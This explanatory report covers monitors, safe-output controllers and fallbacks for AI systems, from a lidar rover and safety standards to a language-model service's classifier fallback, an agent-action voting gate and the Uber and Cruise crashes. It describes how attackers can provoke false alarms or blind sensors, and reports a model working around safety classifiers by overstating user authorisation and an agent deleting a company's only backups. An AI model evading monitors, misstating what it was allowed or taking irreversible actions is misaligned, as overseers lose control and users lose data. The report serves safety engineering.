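The second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The safe domain read the lidar and reduced each scan to three distances, straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. It sent these to the network, which proposed a speed and a turning rate. Each domain could write to one shared memory area and only read the other. The camera belonged to the rich domain, and neither the monitor nor the fallback used it.

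As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe domain limited its speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the obstacle came closer, the rover stopped until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers tuned these zones by sending the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe domain triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. Isolation added little delay, as more than 99% of messages made the round trip between the domains in 10 microseconds or less.

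The researchers imitated an attack by using the rich domain's internet connection to double the network's speed commands, from a maximum of 1 metre per second to 2. The rover wavered from side to side, but the safe domain slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without a safety stop. Nesti and colleagues concede that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The experiment tested the speed limits but not the isolation, because nobody tried to break into the safe domain.

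The simulated attack also removed a speed limit that the design relied on. The researchers had made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false alarms in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. The rover coped in the run they report, but a safe-output controller should not depend on limits that only the AI's side enforces.

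The rover's safe domain was also large. It ran a reduced version of Linux along with ROS 2, a large robotics package that Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The hypervisor shields this software from the AI, but the software is still hard to verify. Three of the seven authors declare financial ties to Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE, so independent tests of the isolation would be valuable.

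### Forcing the system onto its fallback

Isolation prevents an attacker from changing how the controller decides, but the attacker can still trigger interventions with false sensor readings or nonsense proposals from a compromised AI component. Attackers may not need technical skill. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

Nesti and colleagues say that a false reading that stops their rover reduces its performance but not its safety. That claim is reasonable in a corridor, but on a motorway an attacker who can force a car to stop may cause a collision. The most important protection is therefore a fallback that is safe wherever an alarm might trigger it, so that a false alarm causes only delay.

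Milder responses and quick hand-backs limit the delay. If an attacker triggers one false alarm an hour, the system loses 0.3% of its time when the AI regains control after 10 seconds, but a third when the machine has to wait 20 minutes for a person. Automatic hand-back is less suitable when the AI component may be compromised. CLARE can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore it from a trusted backup, but the attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness again.

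If the safe-output controller waits for two different kinds of sensor to agree, false alarms are harder to provoke, but an attacker can suppress a real alarm by blinding either sensor. A compromise is to slow down when one sensor raises an alarm and stop when both do. Designers should also avoid muting a monitor that raises too many alarms, since an attacker could provoke false alarms until the system ignored a real one. It is safer to keep responding and alert a person to the unusual pattern.

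### What the standards ask

The ASTM standard describes this layer in the most detail. In it, the monitor chooses the output and a separate switch carries out that choice. The switch may take instructions only from the monitor, and it must pass on exactly one output at all times. Designers must measure the delays from sensor reading to completed recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and make sure the system detects and handles failures of the protective parts. They may use the arrangement only in conditions where both a monitor and a fallback are known to work.

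A safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop each protective part. ASTM recommends but does not require separating the parts from one another and setting an acceptable false-alarm rate. It also advises designers not to use the arrangement to make up for a badly designed AI component.

ISO 26262, the main standard for cars, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Part 9 covers how to split requirements between components, when components with different grades may share a system, and how to analyse failures that affect several components together. A grade D requirement can be split into two of grade B, into C and A, or into D and ordinary quality management. The last option suits an AI component because the whole grade D requirement then applies to the monitor, safe-output controller and fallback rather than the network.

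The split is valid only if the parts are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement alone. On a shared chip, independence depends on the hypervisor, so the hypervisor needs grade D evidence too. The second condition rules out some uses, such as making a lidar monitor responsible for stopping at red lights.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, applies across industries and discusses using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. The report offers only guidance, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. The project description for TS 22440 from Germany's standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, also includes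 such protection, and ISO/IEC says TS 22440 will consider how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has built its approach from four blocks, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists as trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. A safe-output controller fits most naturally in the last block, which deals with the risk that remains after the other work. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need qualification if something independent fully verifies their output, and safe-output controllers rest on the same reasoning.

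Most of these documents are under revision or still in draft.

| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | The 2021 edition is still in ASTM's 2026 collection |
| ISO 26262 | The 2018 edition applies; ISO's *Road vehicles* draft of a third edition of the software part is with members for comment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 and still current |
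| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft; comments to ISO/IEC on Part 3 closed in April 2026 |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper | Issue 2 dates from March 2024; EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Issue 3 in June 2026 |
| EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI | Published in November 2025; a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* |

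## How do language-model services switch to a fallback?

A service that answers in text can nearly always stop safely, because a refusal rarely hurts anyone. But refusing a harmless request wastes the user's time, so some companies send rejected requests to a second model instead. The main example is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

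Fable's monitor is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests and answers in a few risky areas rather than mistakes. They are meant to stop a correct answer to someone planning a cyber-attack, so in the cost rule a "wrong" output is one that helps an attacker. A weaker model is therefore a sensible fallback. When the classifiers reject a request, a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus series usually answers it, and the answer is safer partly because Opus is less able to produce dangerous help.

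### From a flagged request to a second model

A student who asked Fable about viruses in the week of its release would probably have had the request rejected, because most biology requests triggered the classifiers that week. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a web page the model opened could also have caused the rejection.

How a service handles a rejected request depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the service runs the same request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that this is the default and that users can turn it off. If they do, a rejected request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model by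 hand.

Other companies' software uses Fable through an API (a programming interface), which switches to a fallback only if the developer enables it. Otherwise, the software receives a refusal, usually with the category of the problem, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that the API returns refusals as successful responses, so a company that monitors only errors will miss them. It recommends logging every refusal and every fallback answer, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

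Developers must request the fallback on every call. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and omit the setting. Developers can name up to three fallback models in order of preference, or let Anthropic choose one based on the category. The table shows where Anthropic sends flagged requests.

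| Flagged topic | From Fable 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | No recommended fallback in the API | Refusal | Refusal |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the newest version, lists the same destinations for cybersecurity and biology. The entries for Opus come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. They show that the same model can be a fallback in one conversation and the monitored component in another. Opus 5 takes over biology questions from Fable, and Opus 4.8 takes over cybersecurity requests from Opus 5.

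OpenAI has used different fallback models for different dangers. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model that could answer more carefully, whichever model the user had chosen. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, it sent requests flagged for cyber risk to GPT-5.2, a less capable model that would be less useful to a possible attacker.

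### Staying on the second model

After a switch, Anthropic's apps keep the conversation on Opus until the user selects Fable again. The API records which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation directly to that model for about an hour. Anthropic describes this record as "best-effort", so software using the API has to handle cases where the service tries Fable again sooner.

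Control systems usually hand back control once the machine has moved away from danger. A conversation does not recover in this way, because the rejected request stays in its history and will probably trigger the classifier again. The one-hour limit on the fallback therefore does not show that the conversation has become acceptable. The limit does little harm, though, because the classifiers check every new request to Fable, so handing back too early mostly wastes an attempt.

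A false alarm affects more requests if the conversation stays on the fallback. Suppose the classifiers wrongly reject 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, and the user never switches back. A conversation of 50 harmless requests then has a 39% chance of moving to Opus, and on average Opus answers 22% of the requests.

In software that runs several AI agents at once, only the agent that received the refusal switches to the fallback. The others can still receive refusals, so Bricken and colleagues advise developers to configure each agent separately.

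### A block in the middle of an answer

Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifiers may flag it after the user has seen part of it. If the developer has set up a fallback, the service keeps the text already shown, marks the boundary and has the second model continue from there. The second model receives only the visible text, so it has to finish the answer without the first model's private reasoning or tool requests.

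If a service delivers only complete answers, it discards the first model's partial text, which nobody has seen, and the second model starts over. This avoids joining text from two models. If no fallback is configured, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

The monitor must flag harmful detail before it appears on the screen, because switching models cannot undo what the user has already read. The service could avoid this problem by withholding each passage until the classifiers approved it, but that would delay every answer, including the great majority that need no intervention.

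The switch between models has also become easier to detect. At launch, according to Bricken and colleagues, if Fable's classifiers blocked a streamed answer before the first word, the stream began with Opus's reply and had no marker. Developers had to check the usage record to learn that a switch had happened. The API now puts a marker at the start of such an answer. Later turns that go directly to Opus still have no marker, since no model has declined anything in that turn, but the response includes the name of the model that wrote it.

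### When the fallback is overloaded or also refuses

If the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the API does not try it. It returns the original refusal and the name of a model that the developer can call directly. If every model on the list refuses, the developer receives the last refusal, which serves as the final fallback, like the emergency stop in the arbitration graph for cars.

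This is the right way to fail, because a shortage of computing capacity never causes the service to deliver an answer it has rejected. However, the quality of the service then depends on capacity that developers may forget to arrange. Anthropic advises them to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect. An overload of Fable itself does not trigger the fallback, so a classifier triggers every switch.

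Anthropic charges for requests it rejects in three categories, even if it has not yet produced any output: biology, frontier-model development and the extraction of reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards. It chose these categories because it measured few false alarms in them as of September 2026. A rejected cybersecurity request is free unless the answer had already begun. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for any request rejected before output began.

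### The safeguard that users could not see

Accounts of Fable's launch differ on which topics triggered the safeguards and which safeguards were hidden. Anthropic's launch announcement lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists biology, cybersecurity and frontier-model development, but not distillation.

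The original system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, describes four safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the relevant passage, and Willison (2026) reprints part of it. The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible and switched the user to Opus 4.8. Only the fourth was hidden. It covered the development of frontier language models, including work such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers.

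The hidden safeguard made Fable less effective instead of replacing it with another model. It did this by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity while it worked, or using a lightly retrained version. According to the passage, these measures "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it had the safeguard because Fable could speed up other developers who might lack comparable protections.

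Interconnects accepted the visible safeguards as frustrating but consistent, and objected to the hidden one. It argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned, and that the hidden safeguard looked designed to protect Anthropic's lead. It also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a fallback, as it had for the other topics.

Hiding an intervention keeps a rival from learning which requests trigger it. It would also keep an attacker asking about cyber-weapons from learning this, yet Anthropic had made the safeguard against those requests visible. When an intervention is hidden, a researcher who receives a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak at the task or the safeguard has intervened, so nobody reports the false alarms. Anthropic relies on such reports to narrow its classifiers.

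Anthropic backed down within two days. According to the 11 June changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the frontier-development safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Interconnects welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

The dispute also shows that the popular word "guardrail" explains little. University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on the subject, suggests that the idea may be too simple and that safety engineering could supply more specific ways to control risk. Both versions of Fable's fourth safeguard were guardrails, but one openly replaced the answer and the other secretly degraded it. Anthropic's later account of its safeguards partly addresses York's concern by describing the classifiers as one of several layers, along with training the model to decline dangerous requests and studying patterns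 of misuse afterwards. Anthropic accepts that no single layer is perfect. But listing the layers does not show how much each one contributes or whether they tend to fail on the same requests.

### What independent evaluators were measuring

Organisations that test AI models found that some of the answers they were scoring as Fable's came from Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes their experiences. The share of answers that came from Opus varies widely because the tests cover different subjects.

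| Where | How often the safeguards intervened |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks, mostly science |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's average is therefore a poor guide for any particular user. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one for almost every response, which put Fable's availability for the biologist close to zero.

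Evaluators had to decide whether to count the fallback's answers. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers as part of Fable's score, which put the combination in first place at 64.9. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Treating refusals as failures lowered its overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th. Opus had correctly answered the questions that make up this difference after Fable's safeguards refused them, so the safeguards must have refused at least 37% of the test.

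On Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus, and 22.0% overall. If these rates all covered the same set of tasks, Opus would have helped with about 15% of them, well below the reported 35%. The figures probably do not all cover the same set, so this comparison is less reliable than the one from Vals AI.

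Anthropic's coding tool made it harder to tell which model had written each answer, because it recorded switches in a separate log that evaluators had to search, instead of in the answer itself. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, now records both the requested model and the one that answered, including for turns that went directly to the fallback.

A score that includes Opus's answers measures what the service delivers to customers, while a score that excludes them is closer to what the underlying model can do. Both scores can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier, even if the models stay the same.

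### How broad should the monitor be?

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. Harmless and harmful work can also look alike. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

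Missing a harmful request could do serious damage, while switching to the fallback unnecessarily does little, so it makes sense to switch on slight suspicion. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The fallback made a wide margin tolerable because a student who asked about viruses, for example, still got an answer from Opus.

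On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that trigger a fallback. To do this, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. If the mix of requests was the same before and after, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough for Fable to answer.

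Users should now get Fable's answers to questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. The classifier still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design whose answers could be used for good or harm. Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, though researchers can apply for access with looser safeguards.

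The 85% figure measures the reduction in interventions, not how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no rate. A less sensitive classifier would also produce fewer fallbacks, so outsiders can't confirm from this figure that the new one is more precise.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic first tightened its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the existing safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable and Mythos for everyone, and Fable did not return until 1 July. The company maintains that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it still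 trained a stricter classifier. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

The simple cost rule leaves out losses such as nineteen days without the model. A request that the monitor misses can be harmless in itself and still lead a government to shut down the service, which gives a company another reason to tolerate false alarms.

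By September, Anthropic had relaxed the boundary again. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch and let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is more capable and Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin.

### When the output is an action

A language model that works as an agent can delete files, change passwords or open a company's firewall, and a later verdict can't always reverse these actions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, by He and Yu (2026), illustrates the danger with an agent that has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. The agent finds a backup volume at 95% and a folder on it named "active". It takes the name to mean backups still in progress and deletes the contents, which are the only copies the company could use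 to restore its database.

An ordinary permission system would have allowed the command, because it was correctly written and the agent had the right to run it. Logging would have recorded the loss only after it happened. Switching to a less capable model would not help either, because the danger here is a misunderstanding, and a weaker model is at least as likely to misinterpret the folder's name.

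The verdict therefore has to come before the action. In He and Yu's design, the agent can only submit proposals, not run commands itself. Each proposal lists the resources the agent wants to change, the operations it wants to perform, and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and comes with a signed record of what the agent observed. A panel of other language models, which can read the system but not change it, votes on the proposal. The panel's members have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles can veto. The approval required rises with the action's possible consequences, including how many systems it affects and how hard it would be to undo.

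The safe-output controller, a separate gate, carries out the action only after checking the votes. Each vote contains a fingerprint of the proposal and the evidence.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios involving databases, access rights and cloud software. A single checking model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds depending on the level of risk, which matters little for an action such as deleting a backup.

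The improvement is large, but the test favoured the design. The safety figures exclude the scenarios that He and Yu classed as ambiguous, and an agent in real use will meet many of those. With 500 scenarios, a rate of 0.3% probably reflects failures in only a few of them. As with any set of monitors, the result depends on the models making different mistakes. If three checkers each independently approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, only 0.6% of those changes would get past all three. He and Yu treat models from the same family as likely to fail together unless there is evidence otherwise.

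An agent may also try to get past the gate. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic puts these and similar cases at less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An agent may produce enough outputs for such rare cases to occur, so only the gate should hold credentials that can change the system.

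Rejecting an action is not always safe. In the backup example, the disk keeps filling while the agent waits. A better fallback might be to ask a person, or to move the files elsewhere, which frees the space and can be undone. He and Yu object that human review is slow and that people who approve dozens of harmless requests an hour become careless. That is a good argument against sending every action to a person, but a much weaker one against sending the few that are permanent.

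Interrupting an agent halfway through a job raises a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal in its Managed Agents service ends the turn and leaves the session idle. That would not be a safe state if the agent had moved only half of a company's records to a new database. When the API instead switches models in the middle of an answer, the second model does not receive the first one's tool requests. If the developer's software has already run one of those requests, the second model has no record of it and might repeat it. Developers can avoid this by waiting until the answer is complete before running any tool requests.

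## What has happened in aircraft and cars?

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulators or on small robots. Four cases from real use show how such arrangements behaved when lives were at risk: a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, a test car that killed a pedestrian, a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along the road, and a fleet of robotaxis that stalled in a power cut.

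### Overriding a fighter pilot

A pilot who turns an F-16 hard can black out, and the aircraft may then fly into the ground even though it is working properly. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over just before recovery becomes impossible, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

Its trigger rule resembles a Simplex check. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at that moment, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. It intervenes when the predicted path comes too close to the ground.

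Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second with its wings level, and it pulls up along a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres. It will lose 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 134 metres, before it levels out. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright first, it will lose another 200 metres. The system therefore has to act at 134 metres above the ground in the first case and 334 metres in the second, plus a safety margin in both.

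This also limits nuisance activations. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an alarm at a fixed height of 334 metres would interrupt them constantly. A pilot in level flight 150 metres above flat ground doesn't trigger Auto GCAS, because the predicted recovery loses no height. The developers ranked doing no harm first, avoiding interference with the pilot second, and preventing collisions below both.

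Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected an imminent crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying into terrain and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in service, but they do not confirm the 98% figure because a list of saves omits the crashes it failed to prevent.

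Much of Auto GCAS's design would suit an AI pilot. The system checks where the aircraft is going, regardless of why, so the same check works whoever is flying. Its task is also easier than that of a car's monitor, because terrain doesn't move.

Two features of the system suit an AI less well than a pilot. Defence Blog reports that pilots can override the system. A pilot may have a good reason to do so, but an AI with the same power could cancel the protection just when the AI was wrong. The system also returns control quickly, which is more reasonable after a pilot's momentary distraction than after an AI has misjudged its height, because the AI may make the same mistake again.

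In December 2022, the US Air Force began using machine-learning software to fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023, the software flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said they never needed to during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the AI, but it provides little evidence of how well the override works, because nobody used it. The flights also relied on trained test pilots who were paying attention.

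### One second without braking

Uber also relied on a person to take over from its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car's software did.

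| Seconds before impact | Speed (metres per second) | What the software detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 | A vehicle outside the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 | 19.9 | An unknown, stationary object outside its path | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | 19.9 | A bicycle outside its path | Continued |
| 1.5 | 19.6 | An unknown object partly in its path | Planned to steer around it |
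| 1.2 | 19.3 | A bicycle fully in its path | Suppressed emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 18.1 | The same bicycle, still in its path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car hit the woman at about 17.4 metres per second. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned turn.

The warning of an imminent collision came 4.4 seconds after the software first detected the woman. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians who intended to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained them for it.

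Once the warning came, the software applied a separate rule to choose its response. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second.

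If the danger remained after that second, the car braked up to those limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually and alerted the operator, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay worked like a persistence rule, but the car took no milder precaution while it waited. The NTSB accepted that such a delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected that the delay, combined with a design that did not brake for unavoidable collisions, removed protection the car needed.

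The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules worsened the outcome. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The estimates below assume that the brakes respond at once and that the woman is still in the way when the car arrives.

| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| What the car actually did | 17.4 |
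| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 15.5 |
| The same, but with deceleration building up four times as fast | 10.4 |
| Immediate braking at the car's full capability | 0, after about 21 metres |

Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, which was longer than the time available, so removing only the delay would have made little difference. The limits that kept ordinary driving smooth also weakened the emergency response, so a fallback needs its own limits, based on what the car can physically do.

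Uber later changed all of these rules. Its software kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, began braking without the delay, and braked even when this could only make a crash less severe. The deceleration could also build up four times as fast, as the table's third row shows. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

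Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the delay. However, by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second), compared with 45 in Tempe, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly on faster roads.

### The person behind the wheel

During the second without braking, the operator was the only protection left. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it.

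The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. But the car did not alert the driver when it began suppressing the brakes. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

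Uber had also weakened this protection in the preceding months. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

People become worse at noticing automation failures as those failures become rarer, and the NTSB attributes the operator's inattention partly to this well-known effect. A human fallback may therefore become less reliable as the AI improves, unless the company takes steps to keep the person alert.

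### Two systems that could both brake

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The other was that the car's brake module could not assign priority if both systems sent braking commands.

The car had a second monitor and a second fallback, but no safe-output controller to choose between their commands and Uber's. Switching one of the systems off ended the conflict but also removed the protection it provided.

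Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The emergency brakes would have activated 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (4.5 metres per second) in the other three. In the 17 cases, slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way, so the estimates in the table above may understate the benefit of braking.

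Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. A track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research gives that result some support. The same model of car approached a dummy with a bicycle at the speed of the Tempe crash, and either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The conflict between the systems could also be solved. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a rule for deciding which braking command takes priority. From then on, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

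### When pulling over makes things worse

Unlike the Uber car, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, but it then moved again with her trapped underneath.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that readers should assume both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The technical analysis is also heavily redacted in places.

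A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Cruise's software had tracked her until then, but afterward it classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. The car braked because the software detected something in the road ahead, much as Bansal and colleagues' lidar layer would.

The check worked, but too late to prevent the collision. The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command 0.53 seconds after she entered the lane, and it had slowed by only 0.2 metres per second when it hit her at 8.3 metres per second.

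The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and then had to either stay where it was or pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a "collision detection subsystem" decided which to do based on the type of road user involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. The subsystem, which combined a monitor with a safe-output controller, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

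The car began to move again one-twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 3.4 metres per second. Cruise says in its account of the investigations that an error in the car's map contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's usual term for a safe state. Koopman objects that the term overstates the requirement. The engineering standard that defines it requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it. The Cruise car had already stopped before it pulled over, so it left an acceptable state to try to reach a better one.

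A much cruder check, for wheel slip, limited the harm. The woman's body made one of the front wheels spin, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the car registered a wheel-slip fault and began to slow. It stopped three seconds later, having never detected that a person was underneath. Without the wheel-slip check, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. A fallback that moves a vehicle needs its own independent monitor.

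### Why the Cruise car didn't wait

Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for their guidance, because situations after a collision vary so much that software can easily misjudge them.

The cost rule supports him. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane while staff look at the video. The car should stay where it is unless the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. When a car has just hit something that its software assumed might be a person, the software can't reasonably justify a probability that low. Waiting would do more harm on a motorway, but this collision happened on a city street with a limit of 25 miles per hour.

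Koopman plausibly conjectures that criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If he is right, Cruise gave too much weight to the frequent, visible problem of blocked streets relative to the rare harm caused by a car moving when it shouldn't.

Cruise recalled all 950 units of its driverless software. It estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in 105 days. A company could easily miss such a fault in road tests and then encounter it within a few months of running a large fleet.

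According to Cruise, the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this collision. The update corrects the known error, but the subsystem may misjudge the next unusual collision in a different way. A stronger rule would keep the car still after any collision with a possible person until it had confirmed that nobody was underneath it. Koopman recommends a similar condition before any movement.

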